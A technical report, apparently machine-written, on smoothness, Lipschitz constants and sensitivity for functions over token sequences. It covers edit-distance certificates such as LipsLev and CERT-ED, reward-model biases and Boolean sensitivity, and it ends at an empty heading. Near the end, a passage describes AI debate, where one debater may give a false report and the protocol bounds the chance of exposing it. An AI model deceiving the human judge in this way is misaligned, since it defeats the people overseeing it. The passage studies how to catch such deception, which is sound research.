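# What sharpness and high frequency mean for functions over token sequences

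## Why smoothness needs a new definition for text

A function is sharp, or steep, where a small change in its input produces a large change in its output. It has high frequency where its output rises and falls many times over a short stretch of inputs. Both ideas were developed for functions of real numbers, such as the height of a road at each point along it. Models that read text also compute functions, but their inputs are pieces of writing, and it is far from obvious what counts as a small change to a piece of writing.

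Such a model reads text as tokens. A token is one item of a fixed list, the vocabulary, and can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A string is a finite sequence of tokens. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (2023), a study of methods that turn documents into vectors, uses the same set-up. It numbers the tokens from 1 to D and treats a document as any finite sequence of those numbers. The numbers are only labels, so token 17 is no closer to token 18 than to token 4,000.

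A text classifier sorts strings into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, usually by computing a score between 0 and 1 and comparing it with a threshold. A reward model is a learned model that gives a text a numerical score for how good it is. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the input is a query and a response, and the output is one number for how helpful the response is. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 means an even chance, and a difference of 1 means about 73%.

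Every classifier or reward model has a target function, the correct labelling or scoring that its developers want it to reproduce. Nobody has written this function down, and experiments usually use human judgements in its place.

### Steepness and frequency on the real line

For a function f of a real number, the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of the ratio

|f(x) − f(y)| / |x − y|

over all pairs of different inputs x and y. A function is K-Lipschitz if the ratio never exceeds K. The function 3x has constant 3, while x² has no finite constant, because it gets steeper without limit. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the standard result that ties the ratio to calculus: if f has a slope everywhere, its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope it reaches. A single steep spot therefore fixes the constant for the whole function. Luo (2025),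 in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, accordingly describes it as a measure of worst-case sensitivity.

Frequency comes from Fourier analysis, which writes a function as a sum of waves. The wave sin(2πξx) completes ξ cycles over each unit of x, so it oscillates faster as ξ grows. Steepness also depends on the wave's height. A wave of height a and frequency ξ has a steepest slope of 2πξa. With height 1 and frequency 1, the steepest slope is about 6.3. With height 0.01 and frequency 10, it is about 0.63, a tenth as steep despite the higher frequency.

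### What breaks on a set of strings

Continuity is the first notion of smoothness that stops being useful for text. A function f is continuous at x if its output stays as close as one likes to f(x) for all inputs close enough to x. Under the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two strings of equal length differ, the only string within distance one half of a given string is that string itself, so every function is continuous. Even a model that scores one particular string 1 and all other strings 0 is continuous.

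The Lipschitz condition is also less informative for text. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, and different strings are at least 1 apart, the difference between two scores divided by the distance between their strings cannot exceed 1, so every model is 1-Lipschitz. Models then differ only in how small their Lipschitz constants are.

Whole-number distances change which smoothness conditions are stricter. Hölder continuity limits the change in output to C·d^β, where d is the distance between the inputs and β is at most 1. On a bounded interval of the real line, this is weaker than the Lipschitz condition, because d^β is larger than d when d is below 1. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* points out that under Hamming distance, the Hölder condition is the stricter one. For two strings that differ at four positions, with β = 1/2, the Hölder condition allows a change of 2C and the Lipschitz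 condition a change of 4C.

No string lies between two neighbouring strings. On the real line, a slope is the limit of the change in output divided by the change in input as two points approach each other, but two different strings can't get arbitrarily close. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) adds protective noise to text by swapping single words. Gradient descent can find such noise for images, but a word swap has no gradient, so the method has to search through candidate swaps. A single swap can also destroy the meaning, as in the paper's example of "I love you" becoming "I the you", and there is no text halfway between the two. A continuous function on the line that rises from 0 to 1 must pass through 0.5, whereas a classifier can score one string 0.02 and its nearest neighbour 0.98, with no string at the boundary.

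Finally, strings have no single agreed distance like |x − y| for real numbers. Luo and colleagues note that the conventional Lipschitz constant does not directly apply to text, and they use edit distance, the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. Edit distance meets the four axioms of a distance: it is never negative, it is zero only between identical texts, it is the same in both directions, and the distance between two texts is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Many other measures also meet these axioms. *PerturbScore* (2023), which tries to match changes in text with changes in continuous vectors, lists edit distance, shift in meaning and change in grammar as candidates and acknowledges that the standard can be subjective. For vectors, it treats the length of the added vector as a sufficient measure.

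### Three choices behind every definition

Any definition of smoothness for text therefore has to settle which distance to use, how to weight the inputs, and which function to measure.

One way to define the distance between two texts is to count the edits needed to turn one into the other. Other ways compare embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for tokens, or representations, the internal activations it computes for a whole text. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2018) defines the Lipschitz constant for any space that has a distance, so the constant applies to all of these, but its value depends on the distance chosen.

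A distance under which texts with the same correct label always lie closer together than texts with different labels might settle the argument, but building one is as hard as solving the classification task itself. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves this. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify every new input without error by giving it the label of its nearest example.

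Weighting the inputs means choosing between the worst case and an average. *Competency Problems* (2021), a paper on misleading cues in language datasets, uses "sensitivity" informally for the probability that a small edit changes the label. It compares this with a formal quantity from the theory of Boolean functions, which takes the maximum over all inputs. An average also requires a distribution over inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of twenty tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, so an average over all strings may be nothing like an average over text that people write.

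Measures often combine local and global parts. The robust error that Tramèr and colleagues analyse takes the worst small change to each input, then averages over inputs from the data. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) separates a global Lipschitz constant, which holds for any two sentences, from a local one that depends on one of the two.

One can measure the smoothness of the model, the target, or the difference between them, which is the model's error. Steepness in the model is not a flaw where the target is equally steep. For example, a good classifier of medical claims has to change its answer between "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe", which differ by only one word.

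### False jumps and missed jumps

A false jump occurs when the model's score changes a lot between two close texts although the correct score does not. For example, the responses "Sure. The capital of Peru is Lima." and "Sure! The capital of Peru is Lima." are equally helpful. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* lists a bias toward exclamation marks among the biases of reward models, and a model in which this bias is strong enough would score the second response far higher.

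A missed jump is the opposite error, in which the correct score changes a lot between two close texts but the model's score hardly changes. If the right dose of a medicine is 5 mg a day, "Take 5 mg a day" is correct and "Take 50 mg a day" may be dangerous. A reward model that relies mainly on tone and length would give both answers nearly the same score.

Both errors appear as a jump in the difference between model and target. The difference rises by 0.8 if only the model rises by 0.8, and falls by 0.8 if only the target does. Measuring only the model's steepness will catch the error with the exclamation mark but miss the one with the dose.

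The two-sided view comes from work on images. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argued that image classifiers are too sensitive to changes that do not matter for the task and too invariant to changes that do. They could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. Tramèr and colleagues then formally defined both failures for inputs within a fixed distance of a correctly classified input. Excessive sensitivity means that the model's label changes while the true label is assumed to stay the same. Excessive invariance means that the true label changes but the model's label does not.

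A model that scores text can be too sensitive to some changes and not sensitive enough to others. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports both faults in automatic essay scoring, based on tests of three models on 100 essays from each of eight sets. The checks for overstability, which corresponds to missed jumps, covered facts, coherence, grammar, vocabulary and other things that should affect a mark.

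### What a smooth model must get wrong

A low Lipschitz constant limits false jumps, since a K-Lipschitz model cannot move by more than Kd between two texts at distance d. The same limit forces errors wherever the target moves faster. Let f be the model and g the target, and let s and t be two texts at distance d whose correct scores differ by D. Then

g(s) − g(t) = [g(s) − f(s)] + [f(s) − f(t)] + [f(t) − g(t)].

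The left side has size D. On the right, the middle bracket has size at most Kd, so the sizes of the other two must add up to at least D − Kd. Those two brackets are the model's errors on s and on t, and the larger of them is at least half their sum. The model therefore errs by at least

(D − Kd) / 2

on one of the two texts. The proof uses nothing about the distance except that the model is K-Lipschitz under it.

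Suppose that K = 0.2 and that two texts one edit apart should get scores of 0 and 1. With D = 1 and d = 1, the bound is (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. A model that scores the texts 0.4 and 0.6 achieves this bound exactly. By the McShane–Whitney extension theorem, which Dong and colleagues use for classifiers, scores fixed on finitely many points extend to the whole space without raising the Lipschitz constant, so a 0.2-Lipschitz model with these two scores exists on the set of all strings. The bound shrinks as the number of edits between the texts increases, and it reaches zero at five edits.

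How much an error of 0.4 matters depends on how the score is used. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 would still label both texts correctly. A reward model would lose most of the signal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1 between two scores means that people prefer the better response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 0.2 means about 55%.

Tramèr and colleagues observed the same problem on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images when each pixel changed by at most 0.4. They then altered images within that limit to try to make people read a different digit. People did so for 37% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 88% of those altered by hand. The classifier agreed with the human readers on 60% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade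 ones. The guarantee was the problem because it held the classifier's answer fixed even when the digit people saw had changed. The percentages are specific to digit images, but the argument applies to any distance that does not line up with the correct labels, which likely includes every practical distance for text.

### One function under two notions of neighbour

The roughness of a function over texts depends on which texts count as neighbours. A simple measure of roughness is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours' scores. Suppose four texts, A, B, C and D, have the scores 0, 1, 0 and 1. If they are ordered A–B–C–D, perhaps because each shares most of its tokens with the next, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the same texts, with the same scores, are ordered A–C–B–D, perhaps because A and C mean nearly the same thing and so do B and D, the scores in order are 0, 0, 1 and 1,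 and the sum is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.

Frequency, like roughness, depends on how the texts are linked. Graph signal processing extends Fourier analysis to points joined by links. Its main step, as *Graph Signal Processing* (2023) describes it, is to write a function as a combination of basic patterns, ranked by how fast they oscillate from neighbour to neighbour. Four texts in a row have four such patterns, from a constant one to one that changes sign at every link. In the order A–B–C–D, the fastest pattern carries about 85% of the variation in the scores (the sum of squares around their mean) and the slowest non-constant pattern about 15%. In the order A–C–B–D, the two shares swap. *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods* (2021) makes the general point that the Fourier transform depends on the domain, not the signal, so the choice of graph determines whether the same scores count as high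 or low frequency.

Shuman, Narang and colleagues (2012) give a larger example of the same effect in *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs*. They place one set of values on three graphs with the same points but different links. The sums of squared differences are 0.14, 1.31 and 1.81, a thirteenfold range.

The Lipschitz constant does not reflect the change in the four-text case. If we count distance in steps along the row, each order contains neighbours whose scores differ by 1, and the constant is 1 for both.

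## Steepness under edit distance

The four-text example is ambiguous until we specify which texts are neighbours. Under the simplest rule, two texts are neighbours if a single edit turns one into the other.

### Two ways to count edits

Hamming distance allows only substitutions, so it is undefined for sequences of different lengths, such as "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe". Levenshtein distance, the usual meaning of edit distance, also allows insertions and deletions, so the word-level distance between these two sentences is 1.

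The definition of Levenshtein distance works through two strings s and t from the left. If one of them is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If their first tokens match, both tokens drop out and the comparison continues with the rest. If the first tokens differ, the distance is

1 + min{lev(s′, t), lev(s, t′), lev(s′, t′)},

where s′ and t′ are the strings without their first tokens. The three terms correspond to deleting the first token of s, inserting the first token of t, and substituting one for the other.

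*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) proves that Levenshtein distance never exceeds Hamming distance for strings of equal length. Levenshtein distance can be much smaller. For example, moving the first token of a twenty-token string to the end takes one deletion and one insertion, but it may change the token at all twenty positions.

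The same function can have different Lipschitz constants under Hamming and Levenshtein distance. For example, a function could score a twenty-token string by the fraction of its ten odd-numbered positions that hold the token "a". One substitution changes this score by at most 0.1, so the constant under Hamming distance is 0.1. The string "a b a b …" scores 1, and moving its first token to the end gives "b a b a …", which scores 0. This move takes one deletion and one insertion, a Levenshtein distance of 2, so the constant under that distance is at least 0.5, five times as large.

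The set of allowed edits varies between papers. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) counts a swap of two adjacent tokens as one edit, while Levenshtein distance usually counts it as two. The paper also sets the permitted number of edits as a fraction of the text's length.

### How many texts are one edit away

A text of 20 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000 has 20 × 49,999 = 999,980 possible single-token substitutions, because each position can take any of 49,999 other tokens.

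Inserting a second "very" before or after an existing "very" produces the same string, so counting every insertion separately would overcount. We can count each string once by allowing any token at the end of the text, but only tokens different from the existing token before each one. For a 20-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this gives 50,000 + 20 × 49,999 = 1,049,980 distinct strings. Deletions give at most 20 distinct strings, and fewer if the text has identical tokens next to each other.

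The text therefore has up to 2,049,980 neighbours. Scoring all of them is feasible but takes some compute. Scoring every string two edits away is much harder, since substitutions alone produce about 475 billion strings at distance exactly 2.

### Why the global constant is 1 for every hard classifier

Under edit distance, the Lipschitz constant of any function equals M, the largest change in output that a single edit can cause. If two strings are d edits apart, a chain of d single edits connects them. Each edit changes the output by at most M, so the outputs for the two strings differ by at most Md. The ratio of change to distance therefore never exceeds M, and it equals M for the pair with the largest single-edit change.

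A hard classifier outputs only 0 or 1, so a single edit changes its output by 0 or 1. Any two strings are connected by a chain of single edits, so if no single edit changed the output, the classifier would give every string the same label. Every non-constant hard classifier therefore has a global constant of exactly 1. The same proof works for Hamming distance on strings of a fixed length, using only substitutions.

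The global constant is thus 1 for both a keyword filter and a classifier that checks whether the text has an even number of tokens, so it can't be used to tell them apart. It is also 1 for a one-string function, which takes one value on a single string and another value everywhere else.

### What does tell classifiers apart

One remedy is to measure the steepness of the continuous score that produces the label. A spam score that rises by 0.1 with each exclamation mark, up to a maximum of 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. Thresholding it at 0.5 gives a hard classifier with a constant of 1, which no longer reflects how steep the score was. The score's constant also depends on its scale, since multiplying every score and the threshold by ten multiplies the constant by ten without changing any label.

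The local constant at a text s is the largest ratio of output change to edit distance between s and any other text t. For a hard classifier, the output change is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they agree, so the local constant is 1 divided by the distance from s to the nearest text with a different label. The constant is 0.2 if that text is five edits away and 1 if it is one edit away.

One can also count the neighbours whose label differs. The table gives this count for a text of 20 tokens in which no two adjacent tokens are the same, so it has the maximum of 2,049,980 neighbours.

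| The classifier outputs 1 when | The text | Neighbours with a different label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| the text contains "refund" | does not contain it | 41 | 0.002% |
| the text contains "refund" | contains it once | 50,000 | 2.4% |
| the number of tokens is even | has 20 tokens | 1,050,000 | 51% |
| the text is one particular string | is at least two edits from it | 0 | 0% |

All three classifiers have a global constant of 1. The 41 neighbours in the first row come from replacing any of the 20 tokens with "refund" or inserting "refund" into any of the 21 gaps. Boolean sensitivity is based on the corresponding count for bit strings.

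### From a margin to a guaranteed radius

A Lipschitz constant is useful in practice when it yields a certificate, which is a proof that every text within a certain distance of a given text receives the same label as that text.

The margin is the score of the winning class minus the score of a rival class. If the margin at a text s is m and the margin has Lipschitz constant G, then after d edits it is still at least m − Gd, so the winner stays ahead as long as d is smaller than m/G. With m = 2.6 and G = 1, the margin is at least 0.6 after two edits but could fall to −0.4 after three, so the certified radius is 2. With several rival classes, the overall certified radius is the smallest of the radii for the individual rivals.

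The argument also applies to a reward model that compares two responses. If the scores differ by 1.1 and the model's constant is 0.2, the higher-scoring response stays ahead after any five edits, however they are divided between the two texts.

This kind of certificate is sound but not complete, to use the terms of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). It guarantees that a certified label cannot change within the radius, but it can miss labels that are just as stable. The method needs only an upper bound on G, but a loose bound makes the certified radius smaller than the true radius.

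### LipsLev and convolutional classifiers

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* introduced LipsLev, the first method to compute such a bound for a neural network under edit distance. It applies to convolutional classifiers, which slide a small window along the text, and counts edits to characters.

The bound is built from the constants of the individual layers, because when one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants. Luo and colleagues prove this standard rule in their survey. Levenshtein distance applies to characters, but the layers inside the network pass on sequences of vectors, so LipsLev uses a version of edit distance for vectors. Each insertion or deletion is weighted by the length of the vector, and each substitution by the length of the difference between the two vectors.

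The constant of the embedding layer, which turns characters into vectors, is then the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. Each convolutional layer and the final layer, which produces the class scores, also have constants computed from their weights. With one convolutional layer and constants of 2, 1.5 and 1, G would be at most 3, and a margin of 7 would give a radius of 2.

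Training has to keep these constants small. LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, so the complete network has a constant of at most 1. The paper also tests adding a penalty for large constants instead, using SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences. In one setting without a penalty, the classifier was right on 89.0% of the sentences, but its bound was about 2,850 and it certified none of them. Dividing by the constants gave 62.8% accuracy and certified 7.3%. The strongest penalty gave 56.2% accuracy and certified 55.7%, but a model can reach a high certified share by nearly ignoring its input, as this one did. Giving every sentence the same label is right 55.7% of the time.

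The main results use verified accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the method proves the label stable. On AG-News, a dataset of news items in four topics, the classifier labelled 74.80% of the unedited texts correctly. LipsLev's verified accuracy was 38.80% at edit distance 1 and 13.93% at edit distance 2.

Checking every neighbour by brute force showed that 62.07% of the texts were both correctly labelled and stable at distance 1. LipsLev's figure was 23 points lower because multiplying the constants assumes that every layer meets its worst case at once, which makes the bound loose. Brute force was too slow at distance 2, but the strongest attack tried left 46.47% of the texts correctly labelled, so the true figure lies between 13.93% and 46.47%. LipsLev is less precise than brute force but much faster, taking about a hundredth of a second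 per text instead of 29 seconds.

Longer texts were easier to verify. The AG-News texts that LipsLev verified averaged 259 characters, while those it did not verify averaged 228. The paper describes this as reasonable, because changing one character is less likely to alter the meaning of a long text.

LipsLev does not cover transformers, the architecture of current language models. Their self-attention layers, which combine information across tokens, have no finite Lipschitz constant when the input can be any sequence of vectors, so the product of the layers' constants is infinite. This is a limit of the method, since under edit distance any model with scores between 0 and 1, including a transformer, has a constant of at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on this family of methods, still describes LipsLev as a first step for language.

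### Certificates from random deletions

Another approach avoids analyzing the network's internals by changing how it makes a prediction. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes each word of the text at random with a fixed probability p, runs an ordinary classifier on what remains, and repeats this thousands of times. It predicts the class that the classifier outputs most often. The score of a class is the probability that the classifier outputs it after random deletion.

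This score can't change quickly under edit distance. If we apply the same random deletions to two texts that differ in one word, the deletions remove the differing word with probability p, and the remaining texts are identical. The scores therefore differ by at most 1 − p. If the texts are r edits apart, the deletions remove all the differences with probability p^r, so the scores differ by at most 1 − p^r. With p = 0.9, the Lipschitz constant of the score is at most 0.1, whichever classifier it uses.

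After r edits, the top class's score falls by at most 1 − p^r, and the second class's score rises by at most the same amount. The label cannot change as long as the gap between their original scores is larger than 2(1 − p^r). With a deletion rate of p = 0.9 and a gap of 0.9, this holds for five edits, where the bound is 0.82, but not for six, where it is 0.94. Even the largest possible gap, 1, gives a radius of only six edits. A larger radius requires a higher deletion rate, which leaves the classifier less text to work with.

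Huang and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, a transformer that they trained further on texts with random deletions. On AG-News it labelled 93.33% of unedited texts correctly, compared with 94.84% without deletions, and the median certified radius was 2 words. On spam detection and one of two tasks about unreliable news, the median was 6, the most that their 90% deletion rate allows. The guarantees hold only with 95% confidence because the method estimates the scores from samples. They apply to the combined procedure, not to RoBERTa on its own.

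CERT-ED counts word edits and LipsLev counts character edits, so their results are not directly comparable. However, a guarantee for word edits can be converted into one for character edits. A single-character edit changes one word, splits a word in two or joins two words. Each of these takes at most two word edits, so a radius of 2 words covers every single-character edit. By this conversion, at least half of the AG-News texts are safe from any single-character edit under CERT-ED, while LipsLev could certify fewer than 39%, with a much less accurate classifier.

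In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) keep the method but delete a larger share of longer texts, because a long article can lose 90% of its words and still show its topic, while a twenty-word text would be left with two words on average. They report that the mean certified radius rose by over 50% on average across four datasets, with at most a small loss of accuracy.

Zargarbashi and colleagues try to reduce the roughly 2,000 classifier runs needed for each text. Their version of CERT-ED, again with RoBERTa on AG-News, certified 84.7% of texts as correct and stable at distance 1 and 75.2% at distance 2. The paper's text describes this as edit distance, but the figure caption mentions only insertions. A substitute that needs one run for the certificate reached 66.3% and 43.6% at the same distances. It limits wrong approvals to 5% on average over future texts, so it gives no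 guarantee for any particular text.

Certificates for large language models are more limited. *CluCERT* (2025) provides them only for Hamming distance, so they don't cover even a single inserted word.

### Characters, words and tokens

Edit distance depends on the unit of editing. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "delicious" as one token but splits the misspelling "delicous" into "del", "ic" and "ous". The typo is one edit in characters, one in words and three in tokens. If it lowers a score by 0.6, the slope is 0.6 per character edit or word edit but 0.2 per token edit.

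In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this effect by replacing random characters in some texts and dropping random words from others. At the same rate of corruption, replacing characters produced 4 to 10 times as much edit distance in tokens as dropping words. Part of the gap arises because replacing each character with probability 10% changes about 41% of five-letter words, whereas dropping words at 10% affects only 10% of them. The rest comes from tokenizers breaking damaged words into pieces.

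The number of pieces varies between tokenizers, and the effect of character noise varied between models. Nine models that turn sentences into vectors lost quality at nearly the same rate when words were dropped, with fitted decay rates between 1.41 and 1.57. Under character noise, their rates ranged from 5.68 to 8.70.

Byte-pair encoding is a common method that builds tokens by merging adjacent pieces according to a ranked list of rules. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows that for some lists there is no limit to how far the effect of one changed character can spread. With one list of six rules, the text "aabb" repeated n times becomes n tokens "aabb". Adding a "b" at the front turns it into n tokens "baab" followed by a "b", which is n + 1 token edits from the original sequence.

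The number of tokens that one edit can change is limited if every rule that produces a piece comes before every rule that uses it, as in the list of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. With m rules, one edit then changes at most (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 tokens. This bound is a Lipschitz constant for the tokenizer, which LipsLev had named as a missing requirement for certifying transformers. Multiplying it by a model's constant per token edit gives a constant per character edit. For GPT-2's 50,000 rules, the general bound is about 1.25 billion tokens, which is far too loose to certify anything. In practice, GPT-2 splits a text into word-sized chunks before it applies the rules, which keeps most of the changes local, but Nidhögg's analysis leaves this step out.

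### Edits and meaning

A more serious objection is that edit distance does not reflect meaning. "The film is worth seeing" and "The film is not worth seeing" differ by one word, but a sentiment classifier should label them differently. It should give "The film is not worth seeing" and "Skip this movie" the same label, although they share no words and are six word edits apart.

In the first pair, a certificate can prove that a classifier is wrong, as with the handwritten digits. If a classifier correctly calls "The film is worth seeing" positive and has a certified radius of 1 there, it must also call "The film is not worth seeing" positive, so it misses the jump. Random deletion at 90% limits the change in score between the two sentences to 0.1, so by the (D − Kd)/2 bound the score is off by at least 0.45 on one of them. In tests by Huang and colleagues, accuracy fell most on IMDB, a set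 of film reviews, from 93.47% to 88.26%. They suggest that sentiment may depend more on single words such as "not". These certificates suit news topics better, since adding "not" to a football report doesn't change its topic.

The second pair shows the opposite problem. If a model's score jumps by 0.9 between the two negative sentences, which are six edits apart, the slope is 0.9/6 = 0.15 per edit, compared with 0.9 for the same jump after a one-word edit. A false jump between paraphrases therefore looks gentle under edit distance, although a reader would say that nothing relevant changed. In its limitations section, *AdaptDel* calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

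Edit distance still has advantages that would be hard to match with a distance based on meaning. A short program can compute it exactly, as a whole number, and people who agree on the unit will always get the same answer. It also does not depend on the model under test. CERT-ED splits text at spaces to count edits, whatever tokenizer the classifier uses, so the distance between two texts stays the same when developers retrain or replace the classifier.

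Claims about steepness are also easy to check. Two texts and their scores are enough to disprove a claimed Lipschitz constant, and one can test a certificate at distance 1 by trying every edit. The LipsLev paper did this for AG-News, where a single text had up to 85,686 neighbours.

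## Boolean sensitivity and its extension to language

The share of neighbours with a different label distinguished classifiers that all had a global Lipschitz constant of 1. Researchers studying Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and usually return a single bit, have used a similar count since the 1980s. Bits are simpler than tokens because each bit has only one alternative value, so a string of n bits has exactly n neighbours at Hamming distance 1.

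### Counting flips

Let f be a function that gives every string of n bits an output of 0 or 1. The sensitivity of f at a string x is the number of single-bit flips that change the output:

s(f, x) = number of positions i for which f(x with bit i flipped) ≠ f(x).

For example, the function AND outputs 1 only if all bits are 1. On three bits, its sensitivity is 3 at 111, 1 at 110 and 0 at 100.

*Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov, 2010) traces Boolean sensitivity to Cook, Dwork and Reischuk, who used it to prove a lower bound on the number of steps parallel processors need to compute a function. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete analogue of the smoothness of a continuous function.

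The maximum and minimum sensitivity are the largest and smallest values of s(f, x) over all strings x, and the average sensitivity is its mean over all 2^n strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues also divide the average by n, which gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the output.

Two functions can have the same average sensitivity but differ in their sensitivity at individual strings. On two bits, a function that copies the first bit has sensitivity 1 at all four strings, while AND has sensitivity 0 at 00, 1 at 01 and 10, and 2 at 11. Both averages are 1. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the whole sensitivity profile, which records how many strings have each sensitivity from 0 to n.

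### PARITY, FIRST and MAJORITY

Research on sensitivity in language models often uses the same few functions. PARITY outputs 1 if the number of ones is even. FIRST outputs the first bit. MAJORITY outputs 1 if more than half of the bits are ones. The table gives their values for strings of five bits.

| Function | Sensitivity profile | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 5 at all 32 strings | 5 | 5 | 5 |
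| FIRST | 1 at all 32 strings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MAJORITY | 0 at 12 strings, 3 at 20 strings | 0 | 1.875 | 3 |

At every string of length n, PARITY has sensitivity n, because flipping any bit changes whether the number of ones is even or odd, while FIRST has sensitivity 1, because only the first bit affects its output.

MAJORITY is sensitive only where the vote is as close as possible. Suppose 51 of 101 bits are ones. Flipping any of those 51 changes the outcome, while flipping a zero only widens the margin, so the sensitivity is 51. For every n, the maximum sensitivity is ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, state that the sensitivity reaches n on nearly balanced strings, but n is about twice the correct maximum.

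For most long strings, flipping any one bit does not change the output of MAJORITY. Among all strings of 101 bits, about 84% have sensitivity 0 and about 16% have sensitivity 51, so the average is about 8.

This average grows with the square root of n. Flipping a given bit changes the outcome only if the other bits are tied, and for large odd n the probability of a tie is about √(2/(πn)). Summing this probability over all n positions gives an average sensitivity of about √(2n/π), or 0.8√n. *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) also gives order 1/√n for the influence of a single bit on MAJORITY. According to the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), when n is odd, MAJORITY has the highest average sensitivity of all monotone functions. A function is monotone if changing a 0 to a 1 never lowers the output. A filter that only adds up warning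 signs is monotone, so its average sensitivity can't exceed about 0.8√n, far below PARITY's n.

All three functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1 under Hamming distance. At 101 bits, their average sensitivities are 101, 1 and about 8.

### A factor of four

For functions that output a score, sensitivity can be defined as the sum of squared differences, |f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped)|², over all positions i, instead of the count of flips that change the output. If the outputs are 0 and 1, each flip that changes the output adds 1, so the sum equals the count. Many papers instead use outputs of −1 and 1, where each such flip adds 4, so PARITY on 20 bits would have a sensitivity of 80 instead of 20.

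Hahn and Rofin avoid this by multiplying the sum by 1/4. Kövér and colleagues leave the factor out, which gives the same values because their functions output 0 or 1. The rest of this report uses outputs between −1 and 1 with the factor of 1/4, so sensitivity equals the number of flips that change the output whenever the outputs are exactly −1 or 1.

This version can be used to measure how much sensitivity a threshold adds. Let MEAN be the average of n bits written as −1 and 1. Flipping one bit changes MEAN by 2/n, so each position contributes 1/4 × (2/n)² = 1/n², and the n positions together give a sensitivity of 1/n, or about 0.01 when n = 101. For odd n, MAJORITY is the sign of MEAN, and at n = 101 its average sensitivity is about 800 times as large.

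### Block sensitivity

At some inputs, no single flip changes a function's output, but flipping several bits together does. Block sensitivity, which Nisan introduced, covers this case. A block is a set of positions, and it is sensitive at x if flipping all its bits together changes the output. The block sensitivity of f at x is the largest number of non-overlapping sensitive blocks. It is never smaller than the sensitivity at x, since single positions also count as blocks.

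Rubinstein constructed a function whose sensitivity and block sensitivity are far apart. Its input is 100 bits arranged in 10 rows of 10, with each row split into five pairs of adjacent bits. The function outputs 1 if at least one row contains exactly two ones and they form one of these pairs. At the all-zeros string, no single flip changes the output, so the sensitivity there is 0. Flipping both bits of any of the 50 pairs does change it, so the block sensitivity is 50. The largest sensitivity at any string is 10. For the same construction on n bits, *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* (2019) gives a maximum sensitivity of √n and a block sensitivity of n/2.

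Nisan and Szegedy conjectured that the gap is at most polynomial, that is, some fixed power of the maximum sensitivity always bounds the block sensitivity. When Hatami and colleagues surveyed the subject, the best known bound was still exponential. Hao Huang proved the conjecture in 2019.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) applies block sensitivity to AI debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about a claim so that a human can judge it. One debater breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the opponent picks one of them to check. Suppose the claim is true if most published papers support it. If the debater reports that two thirds of the papers do, but the claim is false, then at least a quarter of the papers reported as supporting it do not. Checking one of the reported supporters at random therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of exposing the error. If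 the debater reports 50 supporters out of 99, a single false report could decide the outcome, and the chance of exposing it may be only 1/50.

These probabilities are 1 divided by the fractional block sensitivity, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that can be assigned to the sensitive blocks when the blocks containing any one position have a total weight of at most 1. The ordinary sensitivity of MAJORITY would not help in the first case because it is 0 when two thirds of a long string are ones. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a debater loses if the fractional block sensitivity of their argument exceeds a set limit. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) had already shown that an earlier protocol's stability condition amounts to a limit on the same quantity.

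### From flips to random replacements

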